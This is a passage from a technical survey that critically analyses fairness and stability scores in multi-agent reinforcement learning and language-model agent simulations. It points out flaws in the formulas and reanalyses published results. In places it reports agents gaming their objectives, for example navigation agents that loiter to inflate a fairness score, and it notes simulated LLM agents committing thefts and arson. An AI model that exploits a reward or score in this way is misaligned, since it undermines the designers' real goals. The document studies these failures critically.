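The score is the total return at $\alpha = 0$ and proportional fairness at $\alpha = 1$, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit it depends only on the worst-off agent. One more apple for an agent with return $R$ adds about $R^{-\alpha}$ to the score. At $\alpha = 2$, an apple therefore counts about a hundred times as much for an agent that has 5 as for one that has 50.

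The table shows scores for four possible outcomes for a group of four agents. The generalised Gini function uses weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, the halving scheme that Zimmer and colleagues used in their experiments.

| Objective | A: 40, 8, 5, 3 | B: 16, 12, 10, 6 | C: 8, 8, 8, 7 | D: 5, 5, 5, 5 | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 56 | 44 | 31 | 20 | A |
| Equality measure | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1 | D |
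| Worst-off return | 3 | 6 | 7 | 5 | C |
| Generalised Gini | 6.25 | 8.00 | 7.00 | 4.69 | B |
| Product | 4,800 | 11,520 | 3,584 | 625 | B |
| Alpha-fairness, α = 2 | −0.68 | −0.41 | −0.52 | −0.80 | B |

The last three objectives all rank B first but order the other outcomes differently. The product ranks A second, although A is very uneven, while alpha-fairness with $\alpha = 2$ ranks C second. By $\alpha = 7$, C ranks above B. The equality measure alone ranks D first, although every agent has more in C than in D.

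### Where the equality measure breaks

The equality measure divides the gaps between agents by the group's total return, so it only makes sense when that total is well above zero. If two agents have returns of −4 and 5, the gap is 9 and the total is 1, so equality is 1 − 9/(2 × 1) = −3.5. If each agent then loses 1, their returns are −5 and 4. The gap is still 9, but the total is −1, so equality rises to 1 + 9/2 = 5.5 even though both agents are worse off. If the total is exactly zero, the measure is undefined.

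When the total is negative, the measure gives higher scores to less equal outcomes. Two agents that lose 5 each score 1, but if one loses 1 and the other loses 9, they score 1.4. Agents trained on this term would do best by concentrating the losses on one of them.

Negative returns occur in these games, as they did for Mohamed and colleagues' inequity-averse agents in Harvest. Any group with a negative total scores at least 1, the value that is supposed to mean perfect equality. If no agent in a group earns anything, the formula gives 0/0 and the programmer has to choose a value. Choosing 1 gives a perfect score to a group that does nothing.

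Adding a constant to every return keeps the total positive, but the measured inequality then depends on the constant. Returns of −4 and 5 have an equality score of 0.79 when 10 is added to each and 0.98 when 100 is added.

The product and alpha-fairness have a similar weakness, because a logarithm needs a positive number. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* handles this by assuming positive rewards and adding a small constant to each expected return. Zimmer and colleagues couldn't apply alpha-fairness to their traffic and data-centre simulations without changing the reward, because the rewards are negative. The generalised Gini function works with negative returns because it only sorts and adds them. The worst-off agent's return can also be used when returns are negative.

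### Levelling down

A weighted sum that includes a fairness term can reward levelling down, which means making a group more equal by taking from those who have more without giving anything to those who have less.

Four agents could receive returns of (25, 5, 5, 5) or (5, 5, 5, 5). Three of them get the same return in both outcomes, and the other gets 20 less in the second. Suppose a reward adds equality, with weight $w$, to efficiency, with weight $1 - w$, where efficiency is the total return divided by 40. The first outcome has efficiency 1 and equality 0.625, so it scores $1 - 0.375w$. The second has efficiency 0.5 and equality 1, so it scores $0.5 + 0.5w$. When $w$ exceeds 0.571, the second outcome scores higher even though no agent is better off.

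A lower weight doesn't fully remove the problem for agents that learn by small steps. With $w$ at 0.5, the starting point (5, 5, 5, 5) scores 0.75. If one agent finds a way to collect a sixth apple without hurting anyone, the score falls to 0.745. It keeps falling until that agent has about 9 or 10 apples, and returns to 0.75 only when the agent has 15. The score reaches 0.81 when the agent has 25, but following small improvements in the score won't lead a learning algorithm there.

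Zimmer and colleagues count a welfare function as fair only if it meets three conditions. Swapping the agents' names must not change the score, moving reward from a richer agent to a poorer one must raise it, and any change that helps someone and hurts nobody must also raise it. They call the last condition efficiency and argue that without it, giving everyone nothing would be as good as giving everyone 100. The equality measure meets the first two conditions (when total reward is positive) but fails the third.

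The generalised Gini function penalises levelling down as long as even the richest agent's weight is above zero, and so do the product and alpha-fairness. The worst-off agent's return is 5 in both of the outcomes above, so using it as the score neither rewards nor penalises levelling down.

Multiplying also behaves differently from adding. For $N$ agents, some algebra gives

$$\text{total} \times \text{equality} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{2N + 1 - 2k}{N}\, R^{(k)} .$$

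With four agents, the product of total and equality is a generalised Gini function with weights of 1.75, 1.25, 0.75 and 0.25, from poorest to richest. Because all the weights are positive, the product can't reward levelling down. It is 25 for (25, 5, 5, 5) and 20 for (5, 5, 5, 5). Jaques and colleagues reported this product for their influence agents. The version of equality in *The AI Economist* has an extra factor of $N/(N-1)$, which lowers the richest agent's weight to zero. Both outcomes then score 20, because extra coins for the richest agent don't change the score.

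### Fairness at each step and over an episode

A designer also has to choose over what period to measure fairness. Suppose two agents take turns picking one apple per step. In any single step, one agent gets one apple and the other gets none, so the equality measure is 0.5, its lowest value for two agents with no negative returns. After 100 steps, each has 50 apples and equality is 1. A fairness term applied to each step's rewards would penalise turn-taking at every step.

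Applying the term to running totals is better, but it still scores some fair arrangements higher than others. Suppose one agent cleans the river for the first half of an episode while the other picks 50 apples, and then they swap. They finish equal, but the equality of their running totals averages about 0.65 over the episode. Swapping every few steps would keep it near 1, but the agents would have to walk a lot between the river and the orchard. If the term applies only to the final returns, both arrangements score 1, but the agents then get a single number at the end of a long episode and have to learn which actions earned it.

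Aloor, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation and Fairness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used running totals. Their agents move across a plane with obstacles, and each has to reach a different goal. Here fairness means that the agents travel similar distances. At every step, the agents receive a bonus of

$$\lambda \tanh(F_t - \tau_0), \qquad F_t = \frac{\mu_t}{\sigma_t + \epsilon},$$

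where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances travelled so far, $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus, $\tau_0$ shifts its zero point, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. $F$ is roughly the inverse of the coefficient of variation, a common measure of inequality that divides the standard deviation by the mean.

Aloor and colleagues also changed how the simulation assigns goals during training, when each agent earns more for being closer to its assigned goal. One version assigns goals to minimise the total distance the agents have to cover. Another minimises the longest distance any agent has to cover, which applies the worst-off objective to travel. They trained three agents in each version, then tested the learned policies without assigned goals on groups of 3 to 10 agents over 100 episodes.

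They report that the fair assignment and the bonus together improved fairness by 21% over the efficient assignment, but increased distance by 7%. Their results also make it possible to separate the effects of the two changes.

| Agents | Fairness: efficient assignment | Fairness: fair assignment | Fairness: fair assignment and bonus | Distance: efficient assignment | Distance: fair assignment | Distance: fair assignment and bonus |
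|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.86 | 2.11 | 2.09 | 4.08 | 4.06 | 4.04 |
| 5 | 1.36 | 1.58 | 1.71 | 5.47 | 5.81 | 5.60 |
| 7 | 1.16 | 1.35 | 1.40 | 7.40 | 7.64 | 8.12 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 10.04 | 10.58 | 11.68 |

The fair assignment alone improved fairness by an average of 17% and increased distance by about 4%. Adding a fairness term to the reward clearly helped groups of five, made little difference to groups of three, and in groups of ten increased distance by 10% without improving fairness. So most of the improvement came from giving the agents a fairer task, and little from the fairness term.

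In crowded settings, Aloor and colleagues saw agents loiter on purpose to even out the distances, which can raise $F$. If three agents have travelled 2, 4 and 6 units, $F$ is about 2.4. If the first agent wanders around for another 2 units, the distances become 4, 4 and 6, and $F$ rises to about 4.9. This is another case of levelling down, because the first agent has wasted effort and the other two have travelled no less.

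### Training on a welfare function

Even when an objective can't reward levelling down, agents still have to learn to optimise it. Zimmer and colleagues tested two such objectives, the generalised Gini function and alpha-fairness with $\alpha = 0.9$. In the main game, ten Pac-Man-like agents of different sizes collect resources, and each agent gets bigger and faster as it collects more, so early leads grow. The other simulations were a three-by-three grid of traffic lights and a data centre with 16 host computers.

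Training agents directly on the welfare function did not work well enough. Zimmer and colleagues got better results on both total income and equality by giving each agent two policies. The first learns to earn reward for the agent itself. The second takes the first policy's suggested action as input and learns to raise the welfare function. The agents mostly use the first policy early in training and switch to the second later, because an agent that can't yet collect anything has nothing to share.

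In the traffic simulation, agents trained this way on the generalised Gini function had the lowest total waiting time of any method tested, so the fairness objective did not reduce efficiency there. Lights controlled by selfish agents did worse than lights on a fixed cycle. FEN, an earlier method by Jiang and Lu that aims for a low coefficient of variation, made waiting times more even than random switching did but produced the longest total wait. In the data centre, the lowest coefficient of variation came from a fixed rule that involved no learning and gave every host the same bandwidth.

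A similar experiment in Cleanup had a more surprising result. In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu and colleagues gave each agent the logarithm of its own expected return plus $w$ times the logarithms of the others':

$$\log V^i + w \sum_{j \neq i} \log V^j .$$

$V^i$ is agent $i$'s expected discounted return from the start of the episode, so taking turns carries no penalty as long as the agents expect similar returns overall. At $w = 1$, every agent tries to maximise the product of the returns.

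Seven agents trained in episodes of 100 steps. With $w = 1$, the group ended up collecting about 120 apples, spread fairly evenly. Agents trained on the plain total collected about 40. Two of them did all the picking while the rest cleaned or did nothing, and the Gini coefficient was close to 0.8.

The agents trained on the total could also have reached the outcome with 120 apples, which would have given them three times the reward, but they failed to learn their own objective. The result therefore can't mean that fairness is a better way to maximise apples in principle. A plausible reason for the failure, suggested by Xu and colleagues, is the credit assignment problem that comes with any team reward. Under the logarithmic objective, the learning signal from each agent's rewards is divided by that agent's expected return, so agents with high returns dominate training less. The fairness term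 may have helped mainly by making the learning problem easier.

Other evidence supports this reading. In Mohamed and colleagues' version of Cleanup, reward-sharing agents did learn to specialise, and they collected more than the groups that shared the work. Xu and colleagues also say that apples were too plentiful in their set-up for competition to matter much, and that the plain sum should be tested with newer algorithms.

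They also varied $w$. The best setting was 0.7, and $w = 1$ was the worst on both apples and equality. Agents with $w = 0.2$ cleaned too little. The Gini coefficient stayed between about 0.05 and 0.2 in all these runs, so the logarithm kept the outcome fairly even whether or not the agents gave much weight to each other.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how the logarithm changes the weight a designer needs. Write $T$ for the payoff from exploiting a cooperator, $R$ for mutual cooperation and $S$ for being exploited. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* derives that mutual cooperation becomes stable once

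$$w > \frac{\log T - \log R}{\log R - \log S} .$$

The payoffs used earlier were 5, 3 and 0, and zero has no logarithm, so the designer has to add a constant to every payoff first. Adding 1 gives a threshold of 0.29, and adding 10 gives 0.55. As the constant grows, the threshold approaches 2/3, the value for plain reward sharing. The constant therefore affects how much fairness counts, even though it looks like a technical fix. Passing the threshold doesn't guarantee cooperation, because with 1 added, mutual defection also remains stable until $w$ exceeds 0.63.

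The same team later tested alpha-fairness in *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning*, setting alpha to 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in Cleanup and Harvest. They proved that an idealised version of their training method never lowers the fair objective from one update to the next and settles where no agent can improve that objective by changing only its own policy. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the group can settle before agents share the cleaning if sharing it would require two of them to change at once.

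In Harvest, the new agents collected slightly more apples than agents trained by similar methods to maximize the total reward, and had a lower Gini coefficient. In Cleanup they were also fairer, but hardly more productive. The earlier proportional-fairness method, which has no such proof, did about as well as one of the two new algorithms in Harvest and collected more apples than the other, and it seemed better than both in Cleanup. The comparison is based on learning curves. Their shaded bands show the spread within a moving window of one curve, so they are little help in judging how much separate training runs would differ.

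Higher values of $\alpha$ generally gave fairer outcomes, but training became unstable above 1. At high $\alpha$, agents doing better than average contribute almost nothing to the learning signal, so the whole group's training depends on whichever agent is learning worst. If that agent explores badly, every other agent learns from its noise. Smaller policy updates helped only partly. Any reward based on the weakest member could have the same problem. The fair assignment in Aloor and colleagues' navigation task avoided it because the simulation computed the best assignment for the worst-off agent, and the agents only had to learn to follow it.

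### When the same agent always loses

Every measure so far gives the same score if the agents swap places. This is usually desirable, since a fair rule shouldn't favour agents because of their identity, but it means the measures don't show which agents are losing when a game repeats.

Suppose two agents play ten episodes, and in each one an agent gets 15 and the other gets 5. The equality measure is 0.75 in every episode. If the agents take turns getting 15, both finish with 100, and equality over the ten episodes is 1. If the same agent gets 15 every time, they finish with 150 and 50, and equality is still 0.75. A score calculated for each episode and then averaged is 0.75 in both cases, so it doesn't reward taking turns. This is one reason it matters whether a designer applies the fairness measure before or after averaging over episodes.

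Grupen, Selman and Lee (2021), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, found a fixed role in a team with no conflict of interest. Several pursuers chase an evader, with a reward of 50 for a capture and −0.1 for every other step. When each pursuer was rewarded only for its own captures, the pursuers didn't learn to coordinate. When they shared the reward, most of them learned to herd the evader toward one designated capturer.

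Grupen and colleagues define a team as exactly fair if an agent's identity gives no information about its reward. In the ten-episode example, the alternating agents meet this definition, but the team with a fixed winner does not. To enforce fairness, they constrain the policies and leave the reward unchanged. If two pursuers swap positions, they must also swap actions, so an agent's role depends on its position and not its identity. They prove that this gives exact team fairness when the agents are identical and each is equally likely to start in any position.

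One pursuer still makes the capture in each chase, so the fairness appears only over many episodes. The definition also ignores how well the team does, so a team that never catches anything counts as exactly fair. The constraint reduced captures more when the task was harder. It made no difference when the pursuers were fast relative to the evader, but the team lost more and more captures as they got slower. Aloor and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Their full method added no distance with three agents but 16% with ten, when the space was crowded.

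Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Welfare*, propose keeping a record for each agent. They set a tolerance band around the mean return $\bar x$ and calculate how far outside it each agent falls:

$$e_i = \max\left(|x_i - \bar x| - \tau \bar x,\ 0\right), \qquad H = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |e_i - \bar e| .$$

Here $\tau$ sets the width of the band as a fraction of the mean, and $\bar e$ is the average excess. For returns of (25, 5, 5, 5) and $\tau = 0.2$, the band runs from 8 to 12. The rich agent has an excess of 13 and each of the others has 3, so $H$ is 7.5. The list of excesses shows which agents are outside the band, which the Gini coefficient doesn't show.

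The summary number $H$ has a serious flaw because it treats returns above the band the same as returns below it. Returns of (20, 20, 0, 0) put every agent 8 units outside the band, so $H$ is 0, the best possible score, although two agents have nothing. Moving one apple from a rich agent to a poor one raises $H$ to 1, which contradicts Nguyen and colleagues' claim that such transfers never raise it. They suggest splitting the measure into two parts when direction matters, which it always does when returns are rewards.

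Their experiments are still useful because they report the worst-off agent's share directly. In one game, four agents compete for a single server. Their training method maximises the total while penalising $H$, and raises the penalty whenever $H$ exceeds a set limit. The table gives averages over 100 runs.

| Method | Server use | Worst-off agent's share | Best-off agent's share | Coefficient of variation |
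|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Selfish learning | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 1.56 |
| Zimmer and colleagues' method, generalised Gini | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 1.71 |
| WQMIX (learns the team total) | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| FEN | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 1.04 |
| FEN with the penalty on $H$ | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.81 |

Random agents look far more equal than most trained ones because they barely use the server and so have little to divide. The agents trained on the generalised Gini function ended with one agent holding the server almost all the time. The problem was the training, which never found the even split, rather than the objective. With weights of 1/2 to 1/16, an even split of a fully used server scores about 0.23 and a monopoly about 0.06, so the monopoly is close to the worst way to use the server fully.

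Adding the penalty to FEN narrowed the gap without reducing server use, but the worst-off agent still got a tenth of what the best-off agent got (an even split would give each about 0.25). WQMIX, which has no fairness term, gave its worst-off agent slightly more than any other method did, but left the server idle about two-thirds of the time. In the same game, Zimmer and colleagues had found that WQMIX produced a good total income but was the least equal method they tested. The two teams got opposite results from the same algorithm, so the training set-up can matter at least as much as the fairness term.

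## What does a stability score measure?

"Stability" in a multi-agent simulation can mean that a shared resource lasts, that agents don't attack each other, that they stay alive, that repeated runs turn out alike, or that no agent can gain by changing its own behaviour. The word also has many definitions in ecology, which Ives and Carpenter (2007) call a fundamental problem in the debate over whether diverse ecosystems are more stable. *Babel, or the ecological stability discussions* (Grimm and Wissel, 1997) inventories the terms and recommends asking which stability property a claim is about, and in which situation. A composite stability score adds together measures of several properties, even though a simulation is often stable in one sense and unstable in another.

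### Where the meanings disagree

In one example, the commons game described earlier, sustainability rose while peace fell. Perolat and colleagues also ran a version in which only one of twelve agents could tag. That agent drove the others out of a territory, which let it harvest the apples there sustainably and earn more than they did.

Stripping the field of its resources can also be stable in the game-theoretic sense. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own policy, and Perolat and colleagues note that shared-resource problems have equilibria that are bad for the whole group.

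In a much larger simulation, survival and peace did not go together. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) put ten language-model agents in a simulated town for 15 days and repeated this with different models. Agents could die by running out of energy or by a vote of the others. All ten Gemini 3 Flash agents were alive at the end, although punches, thefts and arson continued throughout the run. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes, but all of them died. These results come from one representative run per model, though Akkil and colleagues say the broad pattern held in repeat runs. They report eleven indicators separately, without adding them up. A score that gave survival and peace equal weight could rate these two towns about the same.

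Of the possible meanings of stability, low variance is the easiest for a failing group to satisfy. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five language-model agents share a resource, such as a lake with up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents harvest and then talk, and the remaining stock doubles, up to the limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. Groups of Llama-3-8B agents destroyed the resource in the first month of every run, so their survival time had no variance. Groups of GPT-4o agents, the best of the models tested, lasted 9.3 of 12 months on average, but their survival time varied widely between runs.

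A peaceful arrangement can also last only until something disturbs it. When Piatti and colleagues added a greedy newcomer to groups of GPT-4o agents, the share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53% to 33%. A score computed on undisturbed runs can't detect this fragility.

### Scores for a shared resource

Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, combined GovSim's measures into a "system health" score, which they describe as a holistic assessment of stability. They ran groups of four agents, with and without one uncooperative member. The score is

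$$H = \frac{100}{5}\left(\hat m + \hat q + \hat g + (1-\hat e) + (1-\hat o)\right),$$

where $m$ is the number of months the resource lasts, $q$ the share of runs that last all 12 months, $g$ the average harvest per agent, $e$ the Gini coefficient and $o$ the share of harvests above the sustainable limit. The hats mean that each measure is divided by its maximum.

A stability score depends heavily on the maximum by which the designer divides each measure. Cooperative groups of Mistral-7B agents exhausted the resource in one month but scored 64 out of 100, while GPT-5-mini groups with an uncooperative agent lasted six months and scored 23. The published figures fit the formula if each measure is divided by the larger of the same model's two results, with and without the uncooperative agent. Mistral-7B groups lasted at most one month in either condition, so they received the full score for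 survival time.

The order reverses if the three measures where higher is better are instead divided by the best results in the table (12 months, every run surviving and 120 units per agent), with inequality and overuse unchanged. The Mistral-7B groups then score about 35 and the GPT-5-mini groups about 56.

*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines the same five measures but divides each by its theoretical maximum. It weights survival time, survival rate and overuse at 2/8 each, because they directly assess sustainability, and harvest and equality at 1/8 each. Under this formula, the Mistral-7B groups would score about 0.30 out of 1. Nearly all of that comes from the equality and overuse terms, which reflect how the agents behaved during the single month the resource lasted.

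Overuse is a particularly awkward term in a stability score because the count stops when the resource collapses. In Piatti and colleagues' results, Llama-3-8B agents exceeded the limit in 20% of their harvests and Qwen-110B agents in 47%. Yet the Qwen-110B groups kept the resource going for 4.5 months on average, and the Llama-3-8B groups for only one.

### The Societal Stability Score

Kumar and colleagues use their Societal Stability Score to select rules, and they publish each of its terms, so readers can see what the selection rewarded. In their simulation, six agents run on the language model GPT-OSS-120B and move around a 6-by-6 grid for 40 turns. One team of three has to deliver 150 units of wood to a shelter, and the other has to deliver 120 units of stone and 30 gems to a market. Each agent sees only the cells around it and takes one action per turn, such as moving, gathering, depositing,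 giving, sending a message, attacking or stealing. Every ten turns, an overseer eliminates the agent that has deposited the least so far.

Kumar and colleagues give an ethical reason for each of the score's three weights. Productivity gets the most weight, 0.5, on utilitarian grounds, because it measures the group's total output. They base the survival weight of 0.3 on the philosopher John Rawls's priority for the worst-off, who here are the agents that the overseer eliminates. Conflict carries a penalty of 0.2 because attacks and thefts harm others. These reasons support including each term, but they don't explain why survival should get 0.3 and not 0.2 or 0.4.

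The table shows what each term added to the average score over ten runs.

| Rules | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (sabotage, hoard, protect yourself) | 0.131 | 0 | −0.200 | 0 |
| Helpful, harmless, honest | 0.149 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.249 |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.254 | 0.100 | −0.018 | 0.332 |
| Evolved | 0.456 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.556 |

(The formula turns a negative total into 0, as in the first row. The terms in the third row add up to 0.336, slightly more than the published score.)

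Survival adds the same 0.100 under the last three sets of rules because the overseer always eliminates four of the six agents. The survival rate can't exceed 2/6, and 0.3 × 2/6 is 0.100. Agents can only lower this term, by killing each other, as they did under the adversarial rules. The conflict term already penalises attacks, so in practice survival is a second penalty for violence. It can't serve its Rawlsian purpose, because the overseer eliminates the lowest contributor whatever the rules are.

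Conflict is zero under both the "helpful, harmless, honest" rules and the evolved rules, so the 0.307 difference in their stability scores comes entirely from productivity. A score that counted only the amount delivered to the two projects would have ranked them the same way.

This also explains why the ranking stayed the same when Kumar and colleagues tried 27 combinations of weights. The evolved rules always came first, the "helpful, harmless, honest" rules second and the adversarial rules last. No set of positive weights could reverse the first two, because the other terms cancel out and leave a difference of about 0.61 times the productivity weight. The adversarial rules did worse than the "helpful, harmless, honest" rules on all three terms, so any positive weights would also put them last.

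The check left out the rules written by Claude, the only set with both higher productivity and more conflict than another set. Claude's rules would rank below the "helpful, harmless, honest" rules if conflict had more than about 2.3 times the weight of productivity. None of the tested combinations comes close to that ratio, so including Claude's rules wouldn't have changed the result.

The simulation defines success as completing both projects with at least one member of each team alive at the end. The score doesn't include this definition. If both survivors belong to the same team, the society has failed, however much it built. It can still receive 0.6, the highest possible score, because the survival term doesn't record the survivors' teams.

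The productivity figures also need caution. According to the published rules, an agent gathers one unit per turn and the eliminations leave 180 agent-turns in a game, so the agents could gather at most 180 of the 300 units that the projects require. Reported productivity under the evolved rules is 91%. Agents made 0.3 deposits each under the adversarial rules and 6.7 under the "helpful, harmless, honest" rules, yet productivity was similar, at 26% and 30%. The simulation may have used different quantities from those in the paper. Agents under the evolved rules made 18.3 deposits each, so they probably did deliver more, but how much more is uncertain.

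### Fewer messages and fewer gifts

Under the top evolved rule, agents deposit any needed resource immediately, before moving or gathering. Under another, they announce a resource only when they find at least two units on a tile. Social actions fell from 62.2% of all actions under the "helpful, harmless, honest" rules to 0.9% under the evolved rules. Kumar and colleagues interpret this as implicit coordination, in which agents that follow the same ordered rules can predict each other and so don't need to talk.

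A simpler explanation is that an agent that sends a message can't gather or deposit until the next turn, and the score rewards only what reaches the projects. One agent under the "helpful, harmless, honest" rules was carrying wood when it stopped to broadcast where it had found it. Piatti and colleagues saw the opposite effect in GovSim, where discussion has its own phase and takes no time away from harvesting. Communication there reduced overuse by 21%. The fall in messages may therefore reflect the lost turns more than how agents cooperate.

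The "social" category also includes giving resources to another agent. One evolved rule is to share surplus with teammates, but messages and gifts together made up only 0.9% of actions, so the agents can hardly have followed it. The reason given for the rule against attacking is that "minimizing conflict protects score."

Kumar and colleagues also describe a failed set of rules called "Altruistic Helper". It scored 0.22, below the "helpful, harmless, honest" rules, because agents transferred resources to others instead of depositing them. The low score partly reflects a real failure, since wood that agents keep giving to each other never becomes a shelter. But the overseer counts only an agent's own deposits, so an agent that gives away its wood is also more likely to be eliminated. The score has no term for helping, so a rule that leads agents to help teammates without increasing deposits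 gains no advantage in the search.

The evidence supports a narrower label than "societal stability". Under the evolved rules, agents delivered more without attacking each other while the overseer kept eliminating them. But they gave each other almost no gifts, which suggests that they didn't become more willing to help one another.

### The same score in new settings

*Internal vs. External*, published in May 2026 by Niranjani and two colleagues from the first study, used the same score to compare agents without rules, agents that proposed and voted on rules every ten turns, and agents with evolved rules. The grid game now lasted 80 turns, long enough for the overseer to eliminate everyone, and no agent survived in any run. The best run still scored 0.500 because the agents finished both projects without fighting. In the earlier study, the "helpful, harmless, honest" rules left two agents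 alive and scored 0.249.

Agents could now send a message and take a physical action in the same turn. Agents without any rules reached an average productivity of 62%, about twice the figure for the "helpful, harmless, honest" rules in the first study. Not having to give up an action to send a message may have contributed, but the game was also twice as long, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate that effect.

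The more informative test uses a public goods game. Six agents each receive 10 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by $m$ and divides it equally among the surviving agents. An agent can also pay 1 token to take 3 from another. Every ten rounds, the overseer eliminates the poorest agent.

With $m$ at 1.5, each agent gets back 15 tokens per round if all six contribute everything. An agent that keeps its 10 tokens while the other five contribute all of theirs ends up with 22.5, so each agent has an incentive to free ride. The search found three rules for this game: contribute all 10 tokens, spend 1 token to punish anyone who gave less, and announce the intention to contribute fully.

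Niranjani and colleagues then kept these rules but lowered $m$. When $m$ is 0.75, the pool destroys a quarter of what the agents put into it. The table gives average scores over ten runs.

| Multiplier $m$ | No rules | Rules the agents voted for | Rules evolved at $m = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The evolved rules fell from first to last because they kept requiring full contributions. The agents that voted on their own rules knew the current multiplier and outscored the agents without rules at every value of $m$. Across all three games in the study, none of the 30 groups that voted proposed that agents give up points to punish each other. The lack of punishment lowered their scores when contributing was worthwhile but may have raised them when it wasn't.

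The evolved rules' score barely changes in this table, although the agents became much poorer. This is because the paper's appendix defines productivity as the agents' average wealth divided by what a full contributor would earn over all 40 rounds at the same multiplier. When every agent contributes fully, lowering $m$ reduces both figures by the same proportion. Agents live for 30 of the 40 rounds on average, so productivity is about 0.75 at any multiplier. Adding the fixed 0.100 for survival gives $0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.1 = 0.475$, which almost exactly matches the published scores.

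Average wealth under the evolved rules fell from about 450 tokens at $m = 1.5$ to about 225 at $m = 0.75$. The groups without rules also became poorer, from about 284 tokens to 251, but their score rose from 0.332 to 0.513. Scores are therefore comparable only within a row of the table, where all three methods share the same denominator.

At $m = 0.75$, the group earns the most when agents keep their tokens. If productivity is measured against that baseline, the evolved rules score about 0.38, the groups without rules about 0.41 and the groups that voted about 0.43. The evolved rules still come last, but their score now reflects the loss.

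The paper also defines conflict in two ways. Its main text says that conflict in the public goods game means free riding within a team. Its appendix says that it means the share of tokens spent on punishment. The reported conflict is zero in every run, including those where agents kept many of their tokens, so the calculation seems to follow the appendix. (Some of the published scores are slightly lower than zero conflict would give.)

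The choice of definition could change which behaviour scores higher. When $m = 0.75$, a group that keeps all its tokens scores 0.6 under the appendix's definition. If free riding counted as full conflict, the same group would score 0.4, less than the 0.475 for agents that put all their tokens into the losing pool. The main text's definition could therefore penalise agents for not wasting tokens.

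The punishment rule can also keep a bad arrangement in place for most of the game. At $m = 0.75$, an agent that contributes along with everyone else receives 7.5 tokens per round. If it keeps its tokens while the others contribute, it gets 16.25, a gain of 8.75. But if the other five each spend a token to punish it, it loses 15. The penalty exceeds the gain as long as at least three other agents remain to punish it. In the last ten rounds only two others remain, so an agent that keeps its tokens gains 7.5 and loses only 6. The groups with evolved rules had no recorded conflict, as many survivors as the other groups and the smallest variation between runs, but their agents lost a quarter of their income every round.

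## How are the weights chosen?

In many composite rewards, the designer simply states the weights, such as the 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in Kumar and colleagues' stability score. Other designers keep whichever weights gave the best results, calculate them from the game's payoffs, or leave the choice to a program or to other people. These alternatives remove some of the designer's decisions, but someone still has to define a good result.

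### Weights stated by hand

Dong, Li and colleagues, in *Beyond Mandatory Federations* (2025), trained agents in Cleanup and Harvest on an objective with three parts. The agent's own return and the group's average return each have a weight of 1. The third part, a fairness term, has a weight of 0.1 and equals minus the average squared gap between each agent's reward and the group's mean at that step. In training, the method applies the last two weights indirectly, by pulling each agent's policy toward shared policies trained for the average and for fairness. The researchers don't explain in the main text why they chose 1 and 0.1, and they use the same values in three other games about sharing resources.

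The effect of a weight of 0.1 depends on the size of the rewards. When one of five agents picks an apple, the group average rises by 0.2 and the weighted fairness term falls by 0.016. A fine under Hughes and colleagues' rules, which takes 1 from the agent that imposes it and 50 from the target, lowers the group average by 10.2 and the weighted fairness term by about 39.6. Because the fairness term squares the gaps in reward, it has little effect when an agent picks an apple but is by far the largest of the three terms for an agent that imposes a fine. A designer who set the weight with apples in mind would also have set a heavy penalty on fines, perhaps without noticing.

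Dong and colleagues also tested a variant without these two weights, in which agents exchange policy parameters directly. In Cleanup and Harvest, both versions collected more than the other methods in the study and had similarly even rewards. The experiments therefore give little reason to think the values 1 and 0.1 were important.

### Trial and error

Tuning is more common. The designer writes a weighted sum, trains agents on it, watches what they do, changes the weights or the terms, and trains again until satisfied. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten closely, mostly by writing to the authors. Eight teams explained how they had designed their reward, and all eight had tuned a weighted sum this way.

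Knox and colleagues then compared the scores of two imaginary drives, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. They could calculate both scores for nine of the ten rewards, and the crash scored higher in seven of them. Trial and error can miss a fault like this because it shows how one algorithm behaves after a certain amount of training, which may be far from the behaviour that scores highest. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train for longer once they have settled on a reward, so the final agents may find behaviour that never appeared during tuning.

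Tuned weights may also work only with the learning algorithm the designer used. Booth, Knox and colleagues tested this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), using a small grid game for one agent. The agent has to keep itself fed, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the food and water are in different corners. The true objective is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. The designer chooses four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

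Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did on the true objective. They then lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This means that the better of two randomly chosen rewards in the first list is also better in the second only about 54% of the time. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. Some of the disagreement is noise, since each score averages only ten training runs, but the largest reversals held up in 1,000 further runs.

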